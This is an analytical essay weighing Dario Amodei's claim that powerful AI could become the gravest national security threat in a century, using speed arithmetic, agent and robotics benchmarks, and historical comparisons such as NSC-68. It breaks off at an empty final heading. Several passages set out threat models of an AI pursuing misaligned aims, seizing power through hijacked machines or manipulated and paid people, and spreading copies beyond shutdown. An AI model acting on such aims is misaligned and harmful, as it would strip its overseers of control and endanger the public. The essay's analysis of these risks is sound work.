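# Is advanced AI a national security threat on the scale of the gravest threats of the past century?

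## The claim and the thought experiment behind it

A national security threat is something able to cause grave harm to a state or its people. The usual examples are hostile states, their weapons and terrorist groups. In January 2026 Dario Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that artificial intelligence (AI) could soon be such a threat too. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is one of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. He asked readers to suppose that a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He then asked them to imagine being the national security advisor of a major state and having to assess that country. He thought a competent official would probably describe it to the head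 of state as "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever."

### What the country stands for

The imaginary country represents a kind of AI system that Amodei calls powerful AI. He first defined it in an essay of 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and he repeats the definition in 2026 because he wants to be precise about which level of AI worries him. He expects such a system to resemble today's large language models, the technology behind chatbots, though its design or training might differ. It has six properties:

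- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and engineering. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
- It has every interface available to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people, with more skill than the most capable humans.
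- It accepts tasks that take hours, days or weeks and completes them on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new robots for its own use.
- The computers that train it can afterwards run millions of copies of it, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow software and the physical world may hold the copies back.
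- The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or other software. Powerful AI is in effect a very large population of extremely able agents. Amodei calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and the thought experiment imagines it as a literal country.

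The thought experiment assumes a country with a population of 50 million that appears in about 2027, by which time Amodei expects computing clusters large enough to run millions of copies of a model. He writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, but he gives the country a smaller advantage of ten cognitive actions for every one that the rest of the world can take. He leaves its motives open, from complete obedience to aims that people would find strange and alien. The figures are illustrative. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote of 100 million geniuses and imagined a state assigning ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and general science.

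The essay appeared only a year or so before this date. Amodei bases his early estimate on scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. If that trend continues for a few more years, he argues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything. He also points to a feedback loop in which AI, which already writes much of the code at Anthropic, speeds up work on the next generation of AI. He thinks AI may be only one to two years from building its next generation without human help. To show what AI could do in January, he cites METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by their time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability, whereas his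 definition of powerful AI requires AI to do tasks that take weeks.

### The advisor's five worries

Amodei thinks the advisor should begin by asking what the country wants. He believes that if it chose to take over the world, by force or by influence, it would have a fairly good chance of succeeding. He answers the objection that it has no body by saying it could act through robots and the people it directs. The danger therefore depends almost entirely on whether it would choose to take over. He rejects both the view that an AI trained to follow instructions could never do something dangerous unprompted and the view that disaster is inevitable. The argument for inevitability is that power helps with nearly any goal, so a system trained on many goals will learn to seek power everywhere. Amodei replies that this treats a vague conceptual argument as proof. It assumes that a model single-mindedly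 pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models take on a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they learn from.

His own position is more modest, and he considers it more robust. He argues that training produces many odd behaviours that nobody planned, that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and that some fraction will be destructive. Misalignment is the general term for a system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. In a sufficiently capable system, it could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the AI.

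If the geniuses instead do whatever they are told, they are a country of mercenaries, and the advisor has to ask who might hire them. Amodei's concern here is terrorists and individuals who want to kill. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and he argues that few people have both, because someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had the motive but only some of the ability, and failed when it tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. An AI that could guide an ordinary person through such work over weeks or months would supply the missing ability. Researchers call this effect uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a harmful task with AI than with other available means. Amodei worries most about biology, because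 an attack could kill millions and defenders would have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment while the disease spread by itself.

The advisor's next worry is that a dictator, government or company in sole control of the country might gain decisive power over everyone else. Amodei describes four tools such an owner could use: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that could read and interpret all electronic communication, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice better than any human could give. He argues that autocrats today are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, since people sometimes refuse, and that machines would remove this limit. The actors he fears most are, in descending order, the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large datacenters, and AI companies. He admits that naming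 AI companies is awkward because he runs one. He is also unsure whether the threat of nuclear retaliation would still deter attacks, because he thinks powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches.

He fears small groups when it comes to mass killing, but large ones when it comes to seizing power. He argues that seizing power requires enough strength to overcome everyone else, so the strongest actors are the main concern. Destruction requires little strength wherever attack is easier than defence, so the danger in those cases comes from the number of people who might try.

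The remaining worries arise even if the country is peaceful and nobody misuses it. By taking part in the world economy, it could cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth. Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also worries about indirect effects, meaning what might go wrong when a century of scientific progress takes place in a decade, such as risky alterations of human biology, unhealthy dependence on AI companions and a loss of purpose. He reserves the term security risk for an AI that acts on its own, misuse by individuals and small groups, and misuse by states and large organisations, and does not apply it to these economic and social effects.

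### His caveats

Amodei hedges the argument more than its most quoted sentence suggests. He writes that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He accepts that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, and that even if it does, the risks may not appear or different ones may appear instead. He thinks powerful AI has a decent chance of arriving within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few, but says it could be considerably further off, and that many of its effects on society could take some years longer. He denies that misalignment is inevitable, or that anyone can show from first principles that it is even probable.

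He also thinks the odds of coming through are good if people act decisively and carefully. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, reporting on the essay the day it appeared, said this would require AI leaders and governments to be more candid with the public and take the threats more seriously. Quartz observed that the essay resembles a threat assessment but also works as a positioning statement by the head of an AI company.

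### Capability, intent and vulnerability

Security analysts have a standard way of analyzing threats. IEEE's *Threat Assessment*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association, describes threats by capability (what an actor could do) and intent (what it means to do). It treats vulnerability (how susceptible the target is) as a separate analysis. For example, a burglar with the right tools and the intent to use them is a small threat to an empty warehouse with good locks.

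Capability and intent call for different kinds of evidence. An analyst can study another state's forces, technology and command structure, and can often count them, but must infer intentions from leaders' psychology, how they see their situation and the signals they send. The distinction also matters in formal theory. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent" on the stability*, pointed out that older arms-race models follow the growth of military capability and usually cannot represent the moment when a competitive peace turns into a shooting war. Later models represented intent with a variable for the relationship between states, ranging from friendship to hostility. Britain's nuclear weapons could destroy American cities, but no American advisor ranks Britain among the country's gravest threats.

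In these terms, Amodei defines the AI in his thought experiment as extremely capable and deliberately leaves intent open. His worry about autonomy concerns the AI's own intent. In terrorism and the seizure of power, the intent is human, and the AI supplies capability that people would otherwise lack. He addresses vulnerability when he argues that defenders against a pandemic would be too slow, or that a state without comparable AI could not protect itself.

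Analysts also have to judge how likely a threat is. IEEE gives probability of occurrence as an alternative to intent, which makes sense for hazards without intent, such as floods. Misaligned AI doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a system may pursue an aim persistently, as an adversary does, but have acquired it through an accident of training. An analyst would therefore want to know both what the system is trying to do and how often training goes wrong in that way.

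The thought experiment also assumes that the advisor's country has already appeared. A real assessment would have to estimate how likely powerful AI is to arrive by a given date, and then how likely it is to do grave harm once it is here. If, to invent some numbers, the chance of arrival by 2030 is one in two and the chance of catastrophe after arrival is one in ten, the combined chance is one in twenty. Halving either number gives one in forty, but doubting that AI will arrive by 2030 is a different disagreement from doubting that it will be so dangerous. Someone with either doubt could still accept that the country, if it existed, would be the most serious threat in a century.

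### Three separate questions

Discussion of Amodei's claim tends to conflate three questions: whether a future AI of the kind he describes would be a threat on that scale, whether the AI systems of 2026 already are, and whether governments should treat AI as a national security threat and, if so, what they should do. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. A person may be convinced that the country of geniuses would be dangerous but think that present systems are nothing like it, or take present dangers seriously but doubt that security agencies are the right bodies to handle them.

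Amodei's writings separate the questions fairly well, and his answers to them have changed at different rates. In January he reserved his gravest warnings for powerful AI. He wrote that more drastic government action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". For the time being he mainly wanted transparency laws, which require AI developers to disclose their safety practices, and controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

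By June Amodei judged that the risks were "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he said had shown frontier AI to be a real danger to cybersecurity. He now asked for binding rules that would require testing by outside experts and let the government block the release of a model that fails. But he compared the systems of that time with cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill large numbers of people if designers or operators make mistakes. He kept the comparison with weaponizable nuclear material, a threat to humanity as a whole, for systems that might come later, "perhaps relatively soon".

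In September, Amodei also changed his position on pace. In January he had called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and thought democracies could slow down only slightly, if export controls held autocracies back for a few years. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as believing that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026), he warned that in as little as six months, or at most a year, an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to take over the whole internet.

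Scholars of international relations call the political act of presenting an issue as an existential threat that justifies emergency measures "securitization". The advisor's report would be such an act if a government adopted its language and acted on it. Much of the policy debate also relies on the nuclear analogy, which uses nuclear weapons and their control as a model for thinking about AI. People disagree about whether the analogy fits, and a person can accept Amodei's estimate of the danger without accepting the analogy.

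Amodei's claim is also a comparison, but as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) remarked in the Fortune report *Country of geniuses in a data center*, he did not say which national security threat from a century ago he was referring to. He may not have had a single one in mind, since "in a century" can mean that nothing in the past hundred years was worse. But those years include the Second World War and the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, so how much he is claiming depends heavily on which threat he means. In the essay, he comes closest to naming one when he mentions in passing that people once feared Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union might take over the world. Five months later he was more definite, saying that AI would reshape geopolitics as nuclear weapons had, "but potentially even more so".

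## Whether speed, numbers and physical reach make AI comparable to a hostile country

The country Amodei imagines resembles an enemy of the past century only if software in a data center can do roughly what a hostile country does. He gives it great speed, a huge population of experts and some means of acting in the physical world. We can work out much of what speed and numbers would add with arithmetic. The evidence on physical reach comes from experiments, since researchers spent much of 2025 and 2026 giving AI systems office work, laboratories and robots to run.

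### Speed

Amodei says that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, yet he gives the country an advantage of only ten to one. He does not explain the gap, and he may have just wanted a cautious number. But there is good reason to expect a much smaller advantage than AI's speed alone would suggest, because few projects consist only of thinking, and faster thinking does not make cells grow or concrete harden any sooner.

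Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, and it applies equally well here. Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and that AI does the thinking s times faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for everything else and p/s for the thinking. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

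1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and the AI thinks ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, a speedup of about 5.3 times. Making the AI ten times faster again raises the speedup to only about 9.2 times.

| Share of the project that is thinking | AI thinks 10 times faster | AI thinks 100 times faster | AI thinks infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
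| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, even an infinitely fast AI could at most double the project's speed. If thinking takes up nine-tenths of the time, an AI that thinks several hundred times faster than people would make the project just under ten times faster, so Amodei's two figures are at least compatible.

The advantage of speed would vary greatly by activity. Breaking into a computer network or planning a negotiation is nearly all thinking, apart from waiting for other computers and people to respond, while building submarines is mostly physical work. A fast-thinking country would therefore have its greatest lead where it could act through information, and a much smaller one in raising and equipping an army.

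One weakness of the formula is that it treats the steps of a project as fixed. A better scientist may need fewer experiments, or replace some with simulations, which shortens the slow part of the project as well as the thinking. Amodei assumes that his geniuses are better than any human scientist, so the formula probably underestimates them. It is hard to say by how much, because that depends on how many slow steps in science and industry exist only because people have not thought of a way round them.

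### Numbers

Fifty million AI minds working at ten times human speed do as much thinking as 500 million people, more than the population of the European Union. Numbers help in a different way from speed, because many copies can run many projects at once. In the time it takes to design one weapon, a country of such minds might finish thousands of designs. The copies can also try many approaches to the same problem and keep the one that works.

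Copies of an AI cannot shorten a step that has to wait for a physical process. A drug trial that follows patients for a year takes a year even if a million copies supervise it. Copies can run a hundred variants of an experiment at once, but only if they have a hundred sets of equipment, and the world has about as many laboratories as its present scientists need. A country of 50 million AI researchers that appeared overnight would spend much of its time waiting for laboratories. Its greatest advantage would be in work that needs only computers, and it would have to compete with everyone else for the equipment that other work requires.

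### Endurance and office work

Hostile countries can pursue an aim for years, while powerful AI need only work alone for weeks. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how close current systems come to doing so. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed human experts on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and research, and gave the same tasks to AI systems. They then fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating a system's chance of success to the time an expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success. The best models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

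METR's running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The main problem is that too few of those tasks are long. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Finding the task length at which a system fails half the time requires both shorter and longer tasks. If a system completes nearly every task in the collection, the curve beyond that range is based on very few results.

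Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans makes this worse. If some tasks labelled as long are really short, and some labelled as short are really long, success appears to depend less on length than it does, and the fitted curve becomes flatter. For a system that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon look too long. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. On those figures, a measured horizon of 16 hours might really be about 11 hours, or as little as six and a half.

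Sixteen hours is two working days, still well short of weeks, and a 50% success rate would be poor for an employee. A project of five such tasks in a row, with nobody checking the results, would succeed about 3% of the time. Running many copies can partly make up for this. If ten copies attempt the same task independently and someone can recognise a correct result, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.9%. But copies of one model probably tend to fail on the same tasks, so the gain would be smaller, and smaller still in an attack where the first failure alerts the target.

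The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models had weak visual abilities. At those ratios, 16 hours of programming corresponds to about 10 to 24 minutes of ordinary computer use.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a test of AI agents published in June, points to the same conclusion. It consists of 108 office and professional tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim, for example, the agent has to read a guide, use an old-fashioned web portal, match receipts in an email account with bank charges, respond to a new email that changes the claim, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The researchers built copies of 31 web services so they could control what happened,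 and scored each result against an average of 27 checkpoints.

The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, at a cost of about $72 each, and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13%. GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any that take over 163 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the previous version of the test, where a typical task took two minutes.

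The agents were competent at clicking, typing and writing code. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, skipped checks, and guessed when they should have asked the user. Amodei's definition includes asking for clarification, so XLANG Lab tested one of its terms fairly directly, and the June systems did not meet it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Earning more than half the credit on such tasks represents a lot of useful work, but a country's civil service has to complete its tasks.

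### The missing body

Amodei calls the lack of a body the best counterargument to his claim that a country of AI geniuses could take over the world. A hostile state has soldiers who can occupy a city and engineers who can repair a power station, while an AI has only computers. He replies that the geniuses could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. He adds that they may not need machines at all, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. In a footnote, he says AI systems could manipulate or pay large numbers of people.

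The part of Amodei's case about new robots faces the bottleneck described above. The Financial Times' *AI does not mean the robots are coming*, an opinion piece, notes that a mobile robot needs its own source of energy, and that batteries force trade-offs between bulk, power, strength, operating time and cost. Better AI does not make these old physical problems disappear. The piece supports Amodei's case on existing machines, however, because it predicts that AI will change them. A car, for example, needs no new body or power source to drive itself. An AI would gain physical reach faster by breaking into vehicles and industrial equipment than by manufacturing androids, and its success would then depend on how secure their computer systems were.

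The argument that an AI could act through people is harder to dismiss, since companies and intelligence services get things done through strangers. But it conflicts with Amodei's own point that the need for willing people limits autocrats today, because an AI that relied on hired people would have the same limit. It would arguably be in a worse position than an autocrat, who can use courts, police and conscription to make people obey. An AI without a state behind it would have to pay, persuade or deceive each person, and some would talk. This limit would not prevent a plot that needs ten helpers, but it matters much more for governing a continent, which takes millions.

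### Laboratories

AI already directs some laboratory experiments, as Amodei expects powerful AI to do. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to lower the cost of making a standard fluorescent protein using the machinery of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, and a program checked that the robots could make them. The robots then mixed and incubated the samples and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

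Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. (OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports over 36,000 on 580 plates.) The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published method, and produced 27% more of it per litre.

Staff prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. When GPT-5 noted inconsistent measurements, they reformulated several ingredients and tested by hand how well the machines could dispense them. They also bought additional ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed. After the third round, they switched to a different piece of DNA and improved the way they prepared the cell extract. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, which was also when GPT-5 first had access to the internet, a computer and the paper that described the previous record. Smith and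 colleagues credit all of these changes together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-5's own ideas. OpenAI says that the work still needed experienced operators and that nobody has yet shown the result for other proteins.

Each batch was meant to incubate for 20 hours, so six in a row would take five days, and greater intelligence could not have shortened that without changing the chemistry. Yet the project took six months. Most of that time must have gone on other things, such as running hundreds of plates through shared machines, obtaining ingredients and repairing the procedure. Physical constraints did slow the AI, but much of the delay came from logistics, which an organisation with more machines and better management could reduce. A state that owned both powerful AI and many automated laboratories would therefore have a real advantage over someone with the AI alone.

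It is uncertain how far this carries over to other sciences. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, traces automated laboratories back to systems that did not use language models in this way. One of them, A-Lab, made inorganic materials with robots, databases and older kinds of machine learning. Language models add knowledge, planning and flexible interfaces, but they still need all the underlying engineering. A thoroughly automated laboratory may still be able to make only a narrow range of movements. Researchers have directly tested the separate question of whether AI helps people make biological weapons.

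### Robots

Robots come closest to giving AI a body, and the experiments show a striking gap between programming a robot and using its hands.

In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers, none of them roboticists, split at random into two teams, one with Claude and one without, and programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). Claude Opus 4.1, the model of that time, could not do the job alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) repeated most of the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, and approved commands and the move to each new task.

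This was about 19 times faster than people who had an AI to help them, within the range of 10 to 100 times that Amodei gives for powerful AI. But the people were novices, and the four tasks mainly involved writing software. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball but controlled it too clumsily to bring the ball back. The human teams had also failed to program this step, though a researcher with more robotics experience later managed it. People steering the robot by hand with a controller could bring the ball back after some practice.

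Other researchers have let frontier models move robot arms directly, by writing the numbers that specify each movement. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) analysed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 12 collections of manipulation tasks. Astra stated the purpose of each movement, the same model judged whether the movement had worked, and the researchers checked these judgements against 400 actions that people had labelled. Astra corrected 57.7% of its failed movements before the task ended, and half of the tasks it completed included at least one failed movement. Only 0.2% of the failures came from acting on the wrong object or in the wrong order. Most came from gripping objects and lining them up.

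*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance in four models, tested mainly in simulation. Three of them scored between 95% and 99% on following instructions. On general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and opening doors, the four scored between 39% and 47%, while the specialised robot programs on the same leaderboard scored between 63% and 66%. None could stack a bowl, because they kept failing to grip the rim.

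Models did worse on harder tests. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports that three frontier models completed none of 25 tasks in simulation. On an easier set, the best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 32%, and success was lower on robots with more joints to control. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 manipulation assignments. In the same study, Astra also had to make a body sit down on a target. It found the target in six episodes, and in five of those it came within 20 centimetres and tried to sit, but it never succeeded.

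A frontier model can also instruct a separate program on the robot that handles the fine movements. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes four tasks on which this arrangement succeeded in 52 of 80 trials, compared with 41 of 80 for the robot's own program alone. With so few trials, some of the difference could be chance. The combined system succeeded at folding a cloth only 55% of the time, and its successful attempts took over 16 minutes on average.

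These results are strong evidence that the AI of 2026 could not staff a factory or an army with robots, but weaker evidence that Amodei's future country could not. Within a year, Anthropic's models went from failing to connect to a robot to programming it in minutes, even though Anthropic had made no special effort to improve them at robotics. Their ability to handle objects may improve as quickly or much more slowly, and the tests so far don't show which.

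### From capability to power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection, arguing that even extremely capable AI systems would take a long time to change the world. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing applications and adopting them, and hold that each moves at its own pace. In safety-critical fields, adoption lags decades behind what is technically possible because institutions, regulations and working habits change slowly. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

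In slides on the same theme, Narayanan illustrates the stages with computer programming. Language models are the invention and AI code editors are the product. Individuals who use the editors to make simple apps are the early adopters, and a world of highly personalised software would come later, if people adapt to what is possible. He sees a big gap between models and products, and argues that we can't learn whether a product is useful by testing the model it is built on. On this view, even if the country of geniuses is as brilliant as Amodei says, hospitals, ministries and armies could take years to reorganise around its advice.

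Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a related complaint in *AI as Social Technology*. In their view, people who write about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as able as humans at most things, treat it as a magical solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Some of what these writers regard as friction is presumably the work that institutions exist to do.

In the 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the normal-technology view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. A better objection is that adoption is slow when a technology needs other people's consent, and some uses of AI don't need it. A hospital has to satisfy regulators before it lets an AI prescribe drugs, but a criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital's computers doesn't have to satisfy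 anyone. The hospital also has to install its defences through the same slow institutions, so slow adoption could make the danger worse for a time. AI companies are another exception, because they can use their own systems as soon as they have built them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that attackers also have to turn a clever model into a working tool. This is fair, although a small group of attackers should face a much shorter delay than a health service. Their argument is strongest against the fear that the country would conquer the world by military means, because armies have to buy equipment, train people and learn to trust new systems, and even a ruler in a hurry can only speed this up so much. It is much weaker against the fear of theft, sabotage and persuasion over the internet.

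### Territory, supplies and copies

A country has land that its enemies would have to invade. It usually also has farms, mines, factories and power stations, and people who will repair them. A data center stands on someone else's territory and needs cooling, spare parts, staff and a lot of electricity. It also needs advanced chips, which come from a few very specialised factories, and the export controls that Amodei favours take advantage of this. The host government can cut off a data center's electricity or send in the police, which no government can do to a hostile country without going to war.

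In other respects, AI is more worrying than a hostile country. A country of 50 million takes generations to grow, whereas an AI population can double as soon as its owner doubles the computing power. An AI system is also a file that someone could copy to another continent, which is impossible with an army. A thief would need a very large cluster to run millions of copies, so stealing the file would provide the geniuses' skill but not their numbers. Even so, shutting down one building might not end the threat if copies were running elsewhere. Shutting down AI systems would also become expensive once businesses and public services depended on them, so a government might hesitate while the evidence of danger was still unclear.

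All of this assumes an AI that acts without a state's support. If a state owns the data center, it supplies the territory, electricity, factories, soldiers and legal power to give orders that the geniuses lack. The thought experiment then describes an existing country that has acquired an enormous staff of experts, and most of the objections about bodies and supplies are much weaker. The country would still face delays in building and adopting things, but so would its rivals.

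## How AI compares with the gravest threats of the past century

Amodei ranks AI against the other threats of the past century, so his claim depends on how dangerous they were as well as on what AI might do. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and for several decades of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union could have killed hundreds of millions in a day. To compare AI with threats like these, an analyst has to ask the same questions about each: how much harm it did, how much it could plausibly have done, who intended the harm, how much warning there was, and what defence people had.

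### The main candidates

The death tolls below are rough, since historians' estimates for the Second World War and the 1918 influenza differ by tens of millions. The influenza slightly predates the century Amodei refers to, but people still compare other pandemics to it.

| Threat | Harm done | Worst plausible harm | Who intended it | Warning time | Available defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis powers, 1930s to 1945 | A world war that killed about 60–80 million people | Lasting conquest of Europe and much of Asia, with further genocide | The governments of Germany, Japan and Italy | Years | Armies, industry and alliances |
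| Soviet nuclear arsenal, from 1949 | No deaths in war, some from tests and accidents | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, and possibly billions from famine | Soviet leaders, if they chose to attack | Years for the build-up, half an hour or less for a missile attack | The threat of retaliation |
| State biological weapons programs | Thousands of deaths, perhaps hundreds of thousands, from Japanese attacks on China; at least 66 from a Soviet anthrax leak in 1979 | An epidemic that kills millions | Governments, mostly in secret | Little or none | Vaccines and drugs for some diseases, and a treaty without inspections |
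| Influenza, 1918 | Around 50 million deaths | An equally contagious but deadlier strain | Nobody | Weeks to months | Isolation and nursing |
| COVID-19 | About 7 million recorded deaths, and probably over 15 million in all | An equally contagious but deadlier virus | Nobody | Weeks | Distancing, then vaccines after about a year |
| Mass-casualty terrorism | 2,977 deaths on 11 September 2001, the worst attack | Hundreds of thousands of deaths or more, with a nuclear or biological weapon | Small groups | Often none | Intelligence, policing and control of dangerous materials |
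| AI, as of late 2026 | No mass deaths | Millions of deaths or a seizure of power, if powerful AI arrives | People who misuse it, and possibly the AI itself | Years of general warnings, but perhaps no clear final one | Safeguards, testing and the ability to shut systems down |

The harm a threat has already done is a poor guide to how serious it is. The Soviet nuclear arsenal killed nobody in war, yet many people would rank it first. Suppose one threat is certain to kill a million people over a decade, while another has a 1% chance of killing a billion in that time. The second has ten times the expected death toll, but will most likely have killed nobody by the end of the decade. Anyone who ranks the Soviet arsenal first can't dismiss AI just because it has killed few people so far.

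But this reasoning depends on the 1% figure, and people had much firmer evidence about nuclear weapons. The United States had destroyed two cities with them, both it and the Soviet Union had tested larger ones, and from the 1960s satellites photographed the missiles. If a ranking doesn't require such evidence, anyone can rank an imaginary danger first by assigning it a large enough death toll.

The table also suggests that deaths are only part of what people mean by a national security threat. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, over twice as many as died in the armed forces during the Second World War, but few would call it a graver threat to the United States than Nazi Germany. Unlike a virus, the Axis powers wanted to rule the countries they conquered. Much of Amodei's argument is about the loss of self-government, which a population would suffer even if it survived a takeover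 by an AI or by a dictator who owned one.

### NSC-68, an official report on a supreme threat

American officials wrote a report much like the one Amodei imagines. In January 1950, a few months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and Communists took power in China, President Harry Truman ordered a review of American strategy. A group led by Paul Nitze, head of the State Department's policy planning staff, finished the report in April, and it became known as NSC-68.

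Nitze's group argued that the Soviet Union differed from earlier rivals because "a new fanatic faith" drove its leaders to seek authority over the whole world. They believed the outcome of this rivalry would decide the fate "not only of this Republic but of civilization itself." Intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 and would have 200 by mid-1954, enough to do the United States very serious damage in a surprise attack. The group rejected continuing existing policy, withdrawing into isolation or starting a preventive war. They recommended a rapid build-up of military, economic and political strength, but did not say what it would cost. Truman hesitated until North Korea invaded South Korea in June, and he adopted the report's conclusions in September. Military spending more than tripled over the next few years.

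The group did best at forecasting the number of bombs. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile in 1954 at about 150, so its forecast of 200 was too high but reasonable. The number was a less reliable measure of the danger, because the United States had well over a thousand bombs by then, and Soviet bombers could reach most American cities only on one-way missions.

Soviet intent was harder to judge. Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, objected at the time that Soviet leaders cared most about staying in power at home and would not risk that for world conquest. Soviet archives have since given both sides some support. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South but took care to avoid a direct war with the United States. The historian John Lewis Gaddis criticised NSC-68 for letting the Soviet threat define American interests, so that a Communist gain anywhere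 counted as an American loss. Melvyn Leffler, another historian, thought the goals in NSC-68 were mostly old and its main novelty was the call for far more money. Many historians conclude that Nitze's group exaggerated Soviet ambitions and underrated Western strength, though they disagree about how much.

The exaggeration was partly deliberate. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" so that officials would carry out whatever Truman decided. Amodei also wants to persuade people to act, and he too bases his case on a capability he expects within a few years. He could still be right, since Nitze's forecast of the bombs was roughly accurate. But the errors in NSC-68 are a reason to check how strong the defenders will be by then. Amodei's advisor faces a single country of geniuses, whereas in practice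 several companies and at least two states would probably have similar systems at about the same time and could use them for defence.

Amodei is more careful than Nitze's group about intent because he leaves the country's motives open. He therefore cannot rank the threat by capability alone and also needs an argument about what the AI or its owners would want.

### AI by the same measures

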